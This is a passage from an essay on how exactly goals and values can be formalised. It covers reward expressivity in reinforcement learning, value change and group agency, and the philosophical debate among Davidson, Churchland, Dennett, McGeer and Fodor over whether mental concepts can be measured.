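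In this research, a policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation, and a goal ranks policies from better to worse. One language is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. It is more expressive if it can also produce some ranking that the other can't. For example, marks out of ten are more expressive than pass and fail. A teacher can use two of the marks to mean pass and fail, but can't put three essays in order with only two grades. Two languages are incomparable if each can produce a ranking that the other can't.

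### Exactly one cigarette a day

According to the reward hypothesis, every goal amounts to maximising an expected total of reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this claim for the usual kind of reward, Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In their setup, Alice has a task in mind for Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible courses of events. They proved that for each of these three kinds of task, there are some tasks, in some environments, that no Markov reward can express.

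One of their simplest counterexamples has two states and two actions, and Bob has to choose a different action in each state. Suppose a doctor tells a smoker who is cutting down to have exactly one cigarette a day, either in the morning or in the evening. The reward can depend on the time of day, but not on whether she has already smoked. Let *m* be the extra reward for smoking instead of abstaining in the morning, and *e* the extra reward for smoking in the evening. Compared with not smoking at all, her policies score:

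- neither: 0
- morning only: *m*
- evening only: *e*
- both: *m* + *e*

For smoking only in the morning to score higher than not smoking, *m* must be positive, and *e* must be positive for the same reason. But then *m* + *e* is larger than either, so smoking twice scores highest. Discounting later rewards changes the sizes of *m* and *e* but not the argument.

"At most one cigarette" is easier. If each cigarette scores −1, the four policies score 0, −1, −1 and −2, so all three acceptable policies score higher than the unacceptable one. But the three don't tie, and no Markov reward could make them tie without the fourth tying too, since *m* and *e* would both have to be 0.

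The same arithmetic shows that a Markov reward can't require two choices to match unless the state includes the first choice. Suppose a magistrate wants to treat two similar defendants alike, and doesn't mind whether she warns both or fines both. Fining only one must score below warning both, so *m* and *e* must both be negative. But then fining both scores even lower than fining one, when it should score the same as warning both.

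Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and checked how many they could express. In nearly every setting there were some they couldn't, and the proportion they couldn't express tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem therefore isn't confined to contrived cases, but people's goals aren't random sets of policies, so these results don't show how many human values it affects. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), by Skalse and Abate, gives exact conditions for when three kinds of goal that people do have can be expressed: goals that involve several objectives at once, attitudes to risk, or what someone could do as well as what she does. A smoker who wants to be *able* to stop, whether or not she ever does, has a goal of the last kind.

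An ordinary reward can express the one-cigarette rule if the description of the evening includes whether she smoked in the morning. The reward is then 1 for smoking if she hasn't and 1 for abstaining if she has. A reward machine does this systematically, adding just enough memory to turn a reward that depends on the past into an ordinary one. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the method to rewards that vary at random, which standard reward machines can't represent.

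Each yes-or-no fact the machine stores can double the number of situations that need a reward. A record of whether she smoked on each of the last 30 evenings has 2^30 possible values, more than a billion, and she will live through only one of them in any 30 evenings. If only the number of cigarettes matters, and she smokes at most one an evening, 31 values are enough. But somebody has to know beforehand that only the number matters, and her behaviour may not reveal it.

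### Seventeen languages

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formal languages for goals. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether the first language can express everything the second can. The table describes four of the languages, with everyday examples of what they can't express.

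| Language | How it scores a policy | A goal it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected total reward, with later rewards discounted | Exactly one cigarette a day |
| Reward machine | The same, but rewards can depend on a limited memory | A vow that the slightest nightly risk of lapsing ruins completely |
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a statement about the whole course of events is true | Ranking never smoking above smoking at weekends, and that above smoking daily |
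| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step over unlimited time | Avoiding ten bad years at the start |

Suppose the smoker vows never to smoke again but has a small chance of lapsing each evening. If the chance is 0, she keeps the vow forever. If it is 0.001 or 0.5, she is certain to break it eventually, given unlimited evenings. Linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until", can therefore give the first policy a score of 1 and the other two 0. A reward machine can't produce this ranking because its scores change only slightly when the policy changes slightly, so if every chance above 0 gets the same score, a chance of 0 must get that score too.

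This resembles the everyday difference between breaking a principle and falling short of an ideal. But the proof relies on unlimited time. Over 40 years, a nightly risk of 0.00001 gives her only about a 14% chance of lapsing. In a real lifetime, her chance of keeping the vow would fall gradually as the nightly risk increased.

Reward machines, linear temporal logic and long-run averages are incomparable in what they can express, as are two further languages. One of these also scores how a policy spreads its choices over the available actions, and the other applies a function to the expected total reward. Each of the five languages can express a ranking that none of the other four can, so none is the most expressive.

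A utility function over whole courses of events is more expressive than any of the four languages in the table, but it can't express every goal. Suppose the smoker wants at least an even chance of having quit by Christmas and doesn't care how far the chance exceeds 0.5. Any utility function that favours quitting rates a 0.9 chance above a 0.5 chance. Subramani and colleagues point out that, when only finitely many courses of events are possible, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that rankings of lotteries like hers break continuity or independence. They wonder whether such goals are reasonable, which matters for someone designing a machine but less for someone describing people, many of whom break independence.

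Other goals can't be represented on a single numerical scale. A parent who would not accept any risk to her daughter's life for any sum of money, but who prefers more money when the risks are equal, may need two scales, with money only breaking ties. One language near the top of the ordering can express rankings like this. The language at the very top can express everything, but only because its user ranks all the policies directly. With 20 situations and two possible actions in each, the user would have to rank over a million policies, even leaving out those that involve randomness.

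Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive languages are too hard to optimise in general, but they acknowledge that they didn't study the trade-off between expressive power and computation. They also note that a version of reward with several objectives needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state to reach its full expressive power. For 100 states and 5 actions, that is 50,000 reward functions.

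The trade-off isn't strict, though. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists several goal languages as more expressive than Markov reward but still compatible with dynamic programming, an efficient method that works out the value of a situation from the values of the situations that follow. The list is at best a rough guide, because one entry is long-run average reward, and Subramani and colleagues proved that it and Markov reward can each express goals that the other can't.

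### What the numbers mean

Abel and Ho compare goals with sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but describe the same event. Abel and Ho treat rewards and the rules for adding them up as syntax, and the resulting ranking of policies as meaning, so two sets of rewards mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. For example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" may be nearly the same goal, but it is easier to start planning from the second, because one can begin with a single dish.

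Abel and Ho also report a proof by Bowling and colleagues of when Markov reward is enough. A person's preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth about time.

They speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. That may be true of goals, but a ranking of policies still leaves out people's reasons, as the rankings of the two shopkeepers did.

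*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and proposes replacing the reward function with goals and constraints, partly because maximising reward destroys interpretability. This criticism seems right about total scores, since nobody can tell from a score of 7 whether a plan promised a lot of pleasure or just avoided a fright. However, separate goals would not record whether a person was ashamed of one of them.

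### Ranking one's own rankings

Nobody designed these languages to express wants about wants, but a function that gives every policy its own number comes close. As Subramani and colleagues point out, such a function can distinguish two policies that differ only in situations that never arise. Suppose the smoker's friend has hidden her packet where she will never find it. Her evenings are the same whether her policy is to smoke if she finds it or to leave it alone, so no reward or utility function over courses of events can favour either policy. A function on policies can give the second a higher number, which expresses her wish to be someone who would leave the packet alone. But it can't distinguish leaving it calmly from leaving it while fighting a craving, and she wished to be free of the craving.

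We can express the wish itself by letting her rank her own possible rankings. Suppose her options are a cigarette, a nicotine patch and nothing. There are six ways to rank them without ties, and she currently has one of the two that put the cigarette first. When she says she wishes she didn't want a cigarette most, she places the other four rankings above those two. This is an exact version of Frankfurt's second level, and a program could use it.

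A full specification of such wants quickly becomes enormous. The table shows the number of rankings without ties at each level and the minimum number of yes-or-no answers a researcher would need to be sure of identifying any one of them.

| What she ranks | Possible rankings | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The three options | 6 | 3 |
| Her rankings of the options | 720 | 10 |
| Her rankings of those rankings | A number with over 1,700 digits | About 5,800 |

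Each level lets her express more, but the work needed to measure it completely grows much faster. Her own sentence only divided six rankings into two groups. It didn't specify where the patch should rank, and she may have no opinion about that. In everyday speech, people can easily talk about several levels because they leave nearly everything else unsaid. A modeller can do the same by using a partial ranking, as Abel and colleagues allow Alice to do, but the model will then often yield no answer. The ranking also doesn't establish whether the wish has more authority than the craving, which was Watson's objection to Frankfurt.

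### Values as cases of simpler values

Some theories about values are still stated in everyday words because nobody has found a formalism that fits them. In *Value systematization*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo describes how someone comes to see earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. A milder case is someone with many separate worries about harm to nature who becomes an environmentalist.

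Ngo thinks people balance simplicity against conservatism, by which he means preserving the values and goals they already have. Utilitarians give simplicity unusually heavy weight. Most people feel little urge to systematise their taste in food.

A utility function cannot express the sentence "I hate litter because it harms nature". It can give a clean park a higher number than a littered one, but if a man who already dislikes litter becomes an environmentalist, those numbers may stay the same. The change is to how his values are related, and it may affect his behaviour only when he meets something new, such as light pollution. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy can express the relation with an arrow from "protecting nature" to "no litter", but it doesn't explain why he would start to connect the two.

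We can try to make Ngo's balance exact by measuring the length of a written description of a person's values. Suppose the man has 12 opinions about nature, each taking 5 units to write, or 60 in total. A general rule takes 15 units and matches ten of them. He can list the other two as exceptions at 8 units each, which makes 31, or he can give them up. Let *c* be the penalty, in the same units, for giving up an opinion. He will keep the exceptions if *c* is more than 8 and drop them if it is less, so a utilitarian would be someone with a low *c*.

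This captures part of the idea, but the lengths depend on the language used to write the values, a weakness shared by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Ngo notes that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts a person already has, since it would be odd to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. He also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which someone who cared about friendship in general comes to care mainly about particular friends. Our formula could hardly explain this, because a list of friends takes longer to write than the word "friendship". Ngo says his account is vague and will need a more sophisticated notion of simplicity.

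### How Clara changed her mind about honesty

Nora Ammann, who also writes about AI safety, distinguishes three ways in which values change. A person can replace an old value with a new one on the same matter, acquire a new value without losing any, or develop a more nuanced version of an existing value. Her example of the third is Clara, who at first thinks honesty means not knowingly saying anything false, and later decides it also rules out deceiving people with true statements.

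Suppose Clara is selling a car and could say that no mechanic has ever found a fault in it, which is true because no mechanic has ever looked. Her utility for saying this might be 0 before she changes her mind and −5 afterwards. These two numbers fit all three descriptions of the change, but the descriptions lead us to expect different things:

- If concern about deception has replaced her concern about falsehood, she won't mind telling a neighbour that she is fine when both of them know she isn't.
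- If she has acquired a second value, she may mind both remarks, for different reasons.
- If she has refined her idea of honesty, she is likely to say that she used to be dishonest without realising it.

A pair of utility functions can't express "I understand honesty better now". Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph, a richer formalism, could at least record it. An arrow could run from a person's old idea of honesty to their new one, showing that people judged the change to be a gain in wisdom. But the arrow wouldn't explain what made it a gain.

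One could also give Clara a single utility function for her whole life that assigns 0 to misleading remarks before she turns 30 and −5 to those afterwards. She would then have reached a later part of the function without her values changing. Ammann thinks a genuine change could have gone differently. Clara might instead have refined her idea of honesty by working out which white lies are acceptable. Some people reply that only shallow values change, and that these changes serve deeper values that stay fixed, such as pleasure. Ammann answers that we can always invent a deeper value afterwards to explain a change, but that it will then predict very little. A utility function for a whole life can also be made to fit any change afterwards, so it predicts very little too.

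A utility function also needs a list of possible outcomes in advance. People sometimes face a situation they had never imagined and have to form an attitude to an outcome that wasn't on the list.

### Groups that have goals

Game theory describes agents at the same level, such as two people or two countries. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems of people and AIs, thinks that nothing comparable describes how a group relates to members who are agents themselves. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts something as an agent if a description in terms of beliefs and goals is short and efficient. In an interview with Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he explains what a better theory would need:

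- A group and its members should be the same type of mathematical object, so that the group can itself belong to a larger group.
- Agents at one level should be able to have goals about agents at another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.
- The theory should express what is wrong with a cult, in which the group takes agency away from its members, and what is right with a family that makes its members more capable.

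Kulveit also wants a group to be able to have beliefs that differ from its members' beliefs. He says that social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, fails the first requirement because it usually turns a set of agents into something else, such as a contract. A well-known example involving majority voting shows another way it can fail. Suppose three members of a family rank their holidays like this:

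| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Iceland | Camping | Home |
| Father | Camping | Home | Iceland |
| Daughter | Home | Iceland | Camping |

In a family of three, two members prefer Iceland to camping, two prefer camping to staying at home, and two prefer staying at home to Iceland. Each member's ranking fits a utility function, but the majority's preferences go in a circle, so no utility function fits the family as a whole.

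No utility function over profits and sales can express "the company wants its employees to be more loyal", because that sentence is about what the employees want. But it has the same form as the smoker's wish, and we can express it by letting the company rank the employees' possible rankings. Kulveit also applies the idea to single minds, thinking of himself as made up of parts with different desires. The smoker could then be a group in which one member craves cigarettes and the group as a whole wishes that member didn't.

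However, no finite list of rankings can give every agent an attitude to every possible attitude of the others. A list of three or more items can be ranked in more ways than it has items, so it can't include all of its own rankings. A modeller would have to decide which attitudes to leave out.

The cult is a harder case. Its members approve of what they are doing and want what the group wants, so comparing utilities would reveal nothing wrong. We could ask what a member would want if the leader reversed his position tomorrow. If her wants would reverse whenever his did, she has arguably lost some of her agency. A function on policies could express this dependence, because it covers announcements the leader will never make. But a mother who would take up any cause that mattered to her daughter could fail the same test, and few people would say her family had taken away her agency.

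## Why everyday mental concepts resist exact definition

So far, every exact model of believing, wanting or valuing leaves out distinctions that ordinary speakers make easily. The models may only need more time, since it also took people centuries to get from "warm" to a thermometer. But some philosophers think mental concepts differ from temperature in a way that more research won't change, and others think research will lead scientists to abandon these concepts. A theorist of human values would proceed quite differently depending on which explanation they accepted.

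### Beliefs come in bulk

Donald Davidson argues in *Mental Events* that we can't define a belief by behaviour alone, because each repair to the definition adds a condition that mentions another mental state. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "yes" when asked. His answer shows that he believes this only if he understands English, made the sound on purpose and was answering the question, and these conditions are themselves mental.

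Davidson thinks these failures have a common cause, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs and desires affect what people do only in combination with other beliefs and desires, without limit. The smoker will go to the drawer for her packet unless she thinks her daughter will hear, or has just remembered a bet, and so on.
2. We therefore have to ascribe these states in bulk, a thesis known as holism. We choose among the possible ascriptions by how much sense they make of the whole person.
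3. Making sense of someone means following the principle of charity, as readers did with George on Kauppinen's account, and finding her consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". No such standard applies to physical measurement.
4. A strict law linking a belief to a movement or a brain state would let us ascribe the belief without regard to that standard.
5. So there are no such laws.

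Davidson calls the lack of strict laws about the mind the anomalism of the mental. A strict law is one that needs no "other things being equal" clause. He also holds that an observer must be charitable, in the sense of taking most of a person's beliefs to be true, in order to attribute beliefs to that person at all. For example, a child who says that there are cigarettes in the drawer, but thinks cigarettes are a kind of pencil that people eat, hardly has a false belief about cigarettes. If she is mistaken about enough of what cigarettes are, her beliefs are no longer about cigarettes.

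Lepore and Ludwig trace part of Davidson's later work to research on decision theory and measurement theory that he began at Stanford with Patrick Suppes and J. J. C. McKinsey. In *Mental Events* he compares beliefs with lengths. We can assign lengths to rods only if "longer than" is transitive, just as a utility function can represent preferences only if they are transitive. Suppose we lay three rods side by side in pairs and find that the first is longer than the second, the second is longer than the third, and the third is longer than the first. We could say "longer than" isn't transitive, but then we would have no use for the concept of length. We could say laying rods side by side is a bad test, but then it is unclear what we meant by "longer". Or we could say one of the rods isn't rigid. Davidson thinks nothing forces any particular answer on us, because laws such as transitivity and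 the tests we use jointly determine what it is for rigid objects to have lengths.

The student whose choices and prices for bets went in a circle raises the same questions. Perhaps his preferences aren't transitive, or prices are a bad test of preference, or he changed his mind halfway through. We can check a rod's temperature to find out whether it shrank, without considering what would be reasonable. But with the student, we look for the account on which his answers make the most sense as those of someone with reasons.

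Holism and generalizations with exceptions also occur in other sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that holism alone doesn't rule out stating all the conditions in full, and reports that Davidson later acknowledged that every system of measurement is holistic. An entry in the Oxford handbook of the philosophy of mind, also called *Anomalous Monism*, gives the example that tall parents have tall offspring, a generalization that biologists can use in explanations even though it often fails. Only fundamental physics is likely to have strict laws.

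Davidson could accept most of this. He distinguished generalisations that we can keep sharpening in their own vocabulary from those that we can make precise only by switching to another, and he put most of science in the second group. A psychologist can't express the exception "unless she slips on the rug" in terms of beliefs and desires, just as a geologist can't account for a meteorite in terms of sediment. So if mental concepts are special, it must be because of the standard of rationality.

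Suppose neuroscientists build a scanner that reports people's beliefs, and for years its reports match what their friends would say. One day it reports that a smoker believes that her cigarette packet is in the drawer, that the drawer is in the kitchen, and that there is no packet in the kitchen. Meanwhile, she walks calmly to the kitchen drawer and takes out the packet. Davidson would say that the scanner is wrong. People might eventually trust the scanner over everything she says and does, as they came to trust thermometers over touch, but on Davidson's view they would then be measuring something other than belief.

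This is the most persuasive part of Davidson's case, though it doesn't prove that the laws are impossible. The handbook entry describes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's version of the argument, in which laws like the scanner's could leave people with incoherent beliefs. Critics reply that, for all anyone knows, the readings would always cohere. Even if Davidson is right, he has ruled out only a perfect measure. An imperfect one can still be useful, as a kitchen thermometer is to cooks even though no strict law governs it.

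### A theory that may be false

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gives a more drastic explanation. He agrees with Lewis that folk psychology is a theory and that its words get their meaning from its laws. One law is that someone who fears that *p* wants *p* to be false. Churchland compares "believes that *p*" with "has a mass of *n* kilograms", where *p* stands for a proposition and *n* for a number. The laws of folk psychology use relations between propositions, just as the laws of physics use relations between numbers.

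His second premise is that the theory is bad, for three reasons. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how people catch a ball on the run. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and people now apply it to fewer things, since they once explained the wind and the sea by their moods too. And its categories show no sign of fitting into neuroscience. His last premise is that the words of a bad enough theory don't refer to anything. For example, alchemists explained the shine of metals by a spirit they called mercury, but that spirit didn't correspond to anything chemists later discovered.

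If Churchland is right, measuring how much the smoker values her health is like measuring how much spirit a metal contains. Alchemists could have built a scale from shininess and melting point, and might even have agreed on the readings, but the scale would not have measured any single thing. Churchland presents this view, called eliminative materialism, as a possibility to take very seriously, not as something he has proved. He imagines a future science in which a brain state is a complicated shape in four or five dimensions and a sentence is only its one-dimensional shadow. "She more or less believes that smoking will harm her" might then be hard to turn into a number because it captures only part of her brain state.

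The obvious reply is that folk psychology works. Churchland calls people's success at predicting one another remarkable, but he observes that alchemists also had some success with metals, mostly through skills they had learned as apprentices rather than through their theory. To test whether folk psychology is similar, we should look at cases where skill and habit can't help. Suppose a man's sister writes that her train will arrive at platform 3 at 6.14, and he wants to meet her. We can predict where he will be standing at 6.14, although he may never have stood there before. We could predict the same if she had phoned, or had left a note in French that he could read. It is hard to see how we do this so easily if nothing in him corresponds even roughly to "he believes that she will be at platform 3".

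Churchland's list of failures is also a little unfair, because it includes sleep, which folk psychology isn't meant to explain. His point about learning is stronger. Infants learn a great deal before they can understand any sentence, so the basic kind of learning can't consist in storing sentences. This suggests that propositional attitudes are a late addition to the mind, though they could still be real.

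Others deny that folk psychology is a theory. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, argues that it is a mistake to see it as an early science of inner causes. *The Folk Psychological Spiral* notes that people also explain one another by character, habit and social practices, without considering anyone's beliefs. If folk psychology isn't a theory, the charge that it has stagnated is much weaker, because we don't expect a practice such as promising to produce discoveries. Churchland could answer that even someone who predicts a man's behaviour by imagining herself in his place still claims that he *wants* something, and that claim could be false.

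Another common objection is that Churchland can't believe his own view if there are no beliefs. He compares this to a seventeenth-century writer who thinks that every living thing contains a vital spirit, and who argues that a sceptic would be dead if the sceptic were right. The comparison is fair, because the two sides also disagree about whether a claim needs beliefs behind it to mean anything.

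Churchland also denies that rationality sets mental concepts apart. Someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will believe *q*, barring confusion or distraction. Churchland thinks this law is just like the one relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, which holds barring very high pressure or density. The first law uses logical relations and the second uses arithmetical ones, but he sees nothing normative in either. He is right that logic alone doesn't make folk psychology special. But physicists correct the gas law when a gas departs from it, whereas we usually try to correct a friend who believes *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, but denies *q*.

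### Patterns with noise in them

Daniel Dennett's explanation lies between these two. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict something's behaviour by treating it as an agent that has beliefs and desires and mostly acts rationally on them. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that beliefs are real because they belong to a real pattern, even if nothing in the brain matches them one by one.

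He says that data contain a pattern if there is a shorter way to describe them than listing every item. For example, a picture made of 900 dots might show five black bars on a white background. Listing the colours takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If nine dots are the wrong colour, we can instead send a short rule for drawing the bars, plus the positions of the nine exceptions. Each position takes 10 bits, so the exceptions take 90. The bars are therefore a real pattern despite the noise. If half the dots are wrong at random, the rule saves nothing and the pattern is gone.

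Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, which is played on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three turns on, and every other square turns off. Mathematicians have proved that some arrangements could carry out any computation, so a very large one, perhaps trillions of squares, could play chess. Someone who realised that the squares were playing chess could predict the next move in a minute, at some risk of error, whereas predicting every square perfectly from the rule alone would take an enormous amount of work. The player's aims consist entirely of patterns in the squares, all of which are visible, but a person who ignored those aims would miss a great deal.

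This kind of prediction allows for some errors, and two observers may accept different ones. Suppose Brown and Jones each interpret Ella and predict what she will do on 100 occasions. They make the same prediction 80 times and are right in 70 of those cases. In the 20 cases where they disagree, each is right ten times. Each is therefore right 80 times in total, and if there is no pattern in which of them is right in those 20, neither can improve by adopting some of the other's predictions. Dennett thinks there need be no further fact that makes one interpretation the true one. Even if Ella does something momentous that only Brown foresaw, Jones can count it among the errors he expected to make.

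Davidson also allows rival interpretations, but he compares them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella will do. The rival interpretations he describes also differ from Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-reward pairs, which agree about all behaviour. Dennett's view is uncomfortable for a theorist of values because it implies that someone could know everything about the smoker's brain and conduct and still find two good answers to whether she values her health more than smoking.

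One worry is that Dennett attributes beliefs too freely. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) points out that, on his account, any object has beliefs if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will act rationally. Dennett accepts that some computers have beliefs, but he resists the suggestion that the patterns behind these predictions exist only in the observer's mind. Astrologers also see patterns in people's lives, he says, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. By contrast, we can predict that a sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because what people take it to mean matters more than the colour of the letters.

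Dennett shows that rival interpretations can stay tied indefinitely, but how often they do is less clear. His examples are invented, and he admits that in many cases further evidence would favour one side. A few more months of observation might well favour Brown's interpretation over Jones's, or the reverse.

### Words that bind people

All three explanations assume that mental words exist mainly to describe and predict. Suppose two men have each arranged to collect a friend from the station at six, and each has a 0.9 chance of turning up. One says, "I intend to be there", and the other says, "I expect I'll be there". If both stay at home, the second man has made a wrong forecast, while the first owes his friend an apology, or at least an explanation. A measure that only predicts who will turn up gives both men 0.9 and misses this difference in obligation.

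People use many mental words to hold each other responsible. They say "she knew the ladder was broken" to blame someone and "he thought it was his own coat" to excuse someone. If a man says that honesty is one of his values, others are entitled to complain when he lies. A researcher's estimate that he tells the truth 93% of the time wouldn't entitle them to do so. In *Mind-making practices* (2015), the philosopher Victoria McGeer defends what she calls a regulative view, on which folk psychology is largely a practice of forming and regulating minds by shared norms. Leon de Bruin describes a similar position under the name "mindshaping".

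The argument is that mental words are partly for justifying, blaming and committing, while a predictive measure keeps only what helps with prediction. The measure can therefore give two people the same reading when the everyday words rightly distinguish them. This view of mental words may also explain why folk psychology predicts so well, since people who try to live up to what they say about themselves become easier to predict. And it makes Knobe and Roedder's findings less surprising, because the use of a word that helps people decide whom to praise might well depend on whether the thing valued is good.

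A critic can reply that a word's meaning is separate from its uses. People use "poisonous" to warn and to blame, but toxicologists can still measure how poisonous a substance is. Courts use blood alcohol readings to convict drivers, but guilt isn't part of the concept of alcohol. On this view, an intention could be a measurable state that people happen to care about for moral reasons.

The comparison fails in one respect. The amount of alcohol in a driver's blood doesn't depend on what he says about it, but if somebody asks the first man whether he is coming to the station, he may not have decided yet, and he can decide by saying yes. In that case, there was no intention to measure before he answered. The idea that an answer can create the state it reports seems right for intentions, and plausible for principles and values, which people partly take on by declaring them. It hardly applies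 to cravings, since nobody acquires a craving by announcing one, and ordinary beliefs about trains and ladders are somewhere in between.

### Fodor's defence

Jerry Fodor thought nothing was fundamentally wrong with folk psychology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* says he aimed to vindicate the core of folk psychology within a physicalist view of the world.

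The first reason is that everyday principles about the mind have exceptions. *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay* (Horgan and Woodward, 1985) adds conditions to the familiar principle that people do what they believe will get them what they want. The person must have no stronger conflicting desire, believe she can perform the action, and know of no better way to get what she wants. Even then, the principle holds only if other things are equal. Fodor does not consider this last qualification a flaw. Geologists can count it as a law that one layer of rock lies below another, other things being equal, even though an earthquake may have turned the layers over.

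The second part explains how thoughts could be physical and still follow reason. A pocket calculator responds only to electrical patterns, but engineers have arranged those patterns so that its answers are arithmetically correct. Fodor proposed that the brain contains structures like sentences, in a "language of thought". A process could take structures of the form "if P then Q" and "P" and produce "Q". It would respond only to their shapes, yet it would never derive a falsehood from truths. As *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015) puts it, an attitude causes behaviour through its syntax, which reflects what the attitude means.

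If this is right, Fodor has an answer to each of the other explanations. The machinery of thought already follows logic, so rationality isn't the foreign standard that Davidson thinks keeps mental and physical descriptions apart. Folk psychology succeeds because it is roughly true, so Churchland is wrong to expect its end. Brown and Jones only seem tied, since one of them may have correctly described the sentences in Ella's head. Fodor could reply to McGeer that people can hold someone to their intentions only if that person has intentions.

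*Jerry Fodor's Psychosemantics* lists three standing worries about Fodor's project, including holism about meaning. If what the smoker means by "cigarette" depends on everything else she believes, then perhaps nobody else shares any of her beliefs, and no law about people who believe the same thing could cover two people. A related defense of folk psychology treats its terms as names for abstract roles that many kinds of matter could fill. Churchland objects that an alchemist could have defended belief in spirits the same way, by redefining "having the spirit of mercury" as being disposed to shine, melt and mix with other metals. Churchland concedes that this isn't entirely fair to Fodor, who thinks evidence should decide which abstract description fits people best.

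Dennett doubts that a sharp pattern needs a sharp cause. He starts with a picture in which black dots are denser in some places than in others. A computer then repeatedly picks a small group of neighbouring dots at random and recolours the group by majority vote. Clear bars eventually appear, although the computer has no rule for drawing bars. The brain may produce orderly reasoning in a similar way, without containing any sentences. If so, the success of folk psychology isn't good evidence for a language of thought.

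Even if Fodor is right, his defence doesn't give a modeller everything she needs. It explains how the smoker could want a cigarette and act on that desire, but a sentence in the smoker's head doesn't specify how strong the desire is. An exact model also needs a number for how often other things are equal, which the phrase "other things being equal" doesn't provide.

### Where exact models should work

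The five views lead us to expect different successes and failures from exact models, and they recommend different treatment of the everyday terms.

| View | Exact models should do well | Exact models should do badly | What to do with the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | When the task fixes most of a person's other attitudes | When new background beliefs keep mattering | Keep them, and treat each model as an approximation for one setting |
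| Churchland | When they describe the brain in its own vocabulary | When they rely on beliefs and desires, above all in learning and mental illness | Drop them in the end |
| Dennett | At rough prediction of fairly rational conduct | At finding the one true set of attitudes | Keep them, and choose the description that suits the purpose |
| Regulative view | At forecasting what people will do | At saying what people have committed themselves to or deserve blame for | Split them into predictive and normative concepts |
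| Fodor | More and more widely, as researchers identify what interferes | Where something outside psychology interferes | Keep them, and revise the details |

The example of the student and the food trucks hardly helps us choose between the views of Davidson, Dennett and Fodor, because all three would expect a model to do well there. Researchers could test the views better by estimating the same person's attitudes in two unrelated settings. They could measure how much the smoker wants to stop from the prices she accepts in a laboratory, and again from months of conversations with her doctor. Fodor would expect the two estimates to converge as researchers learned what was distorting each. Davidson would expect them to agree only after researchers had added many more of her attitudes to both models, and he would not expect the list ever to be complete. Dennett could accept two estimates that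 never agreed but predicted her conduct equally well.

Preference reversals fit Fodor's view of exceptions. People's choices disagreed with their prices even for simple bets, but psychologists traced most of the disagreement to people overpricing long shots. Fodor would expect an exception to have an identifiable cause like this.

It is too early to judge the prediction Churchland made in 1981, since alchemy lasted for many centuries before chemistry replaced it. So far, the best-known revision to come from neuroscience has split one everyday concept into wanting and liking, and kept both. This is a much milder change than chemistry made when it abandoned the alchemists' spirit of mercury.

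Researchers could test the regulative view by telling people what a model predicts about them. Unlike a weather forecast, such a prediction may affect the outcome. A woman who hears that she has a 0.95 chance of smoking tonight may take it as a challenge or as an excuse. A model could include her reaction as another cause and predict that too, but she would still have to decide before the evening whether to treat the forecast as a fact about herself or as something to prove wrong.
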